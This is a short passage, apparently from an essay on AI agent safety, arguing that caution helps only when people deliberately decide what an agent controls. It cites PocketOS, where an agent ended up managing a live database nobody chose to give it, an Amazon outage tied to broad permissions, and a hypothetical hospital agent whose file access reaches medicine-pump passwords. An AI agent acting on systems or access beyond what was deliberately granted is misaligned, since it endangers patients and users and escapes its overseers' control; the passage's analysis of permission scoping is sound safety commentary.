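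Caution also helps only when someone decides what an agent can control. PocketOS never chose to let an agent manage its live database, and the engineer involved in Amazon's December 2025 outage had broader permissions than Amazon expected. A hospital could decide that no agent is reliable enough to set medicine doses, then let one organize files on a network where the passwords for its medicine pumps are stored.
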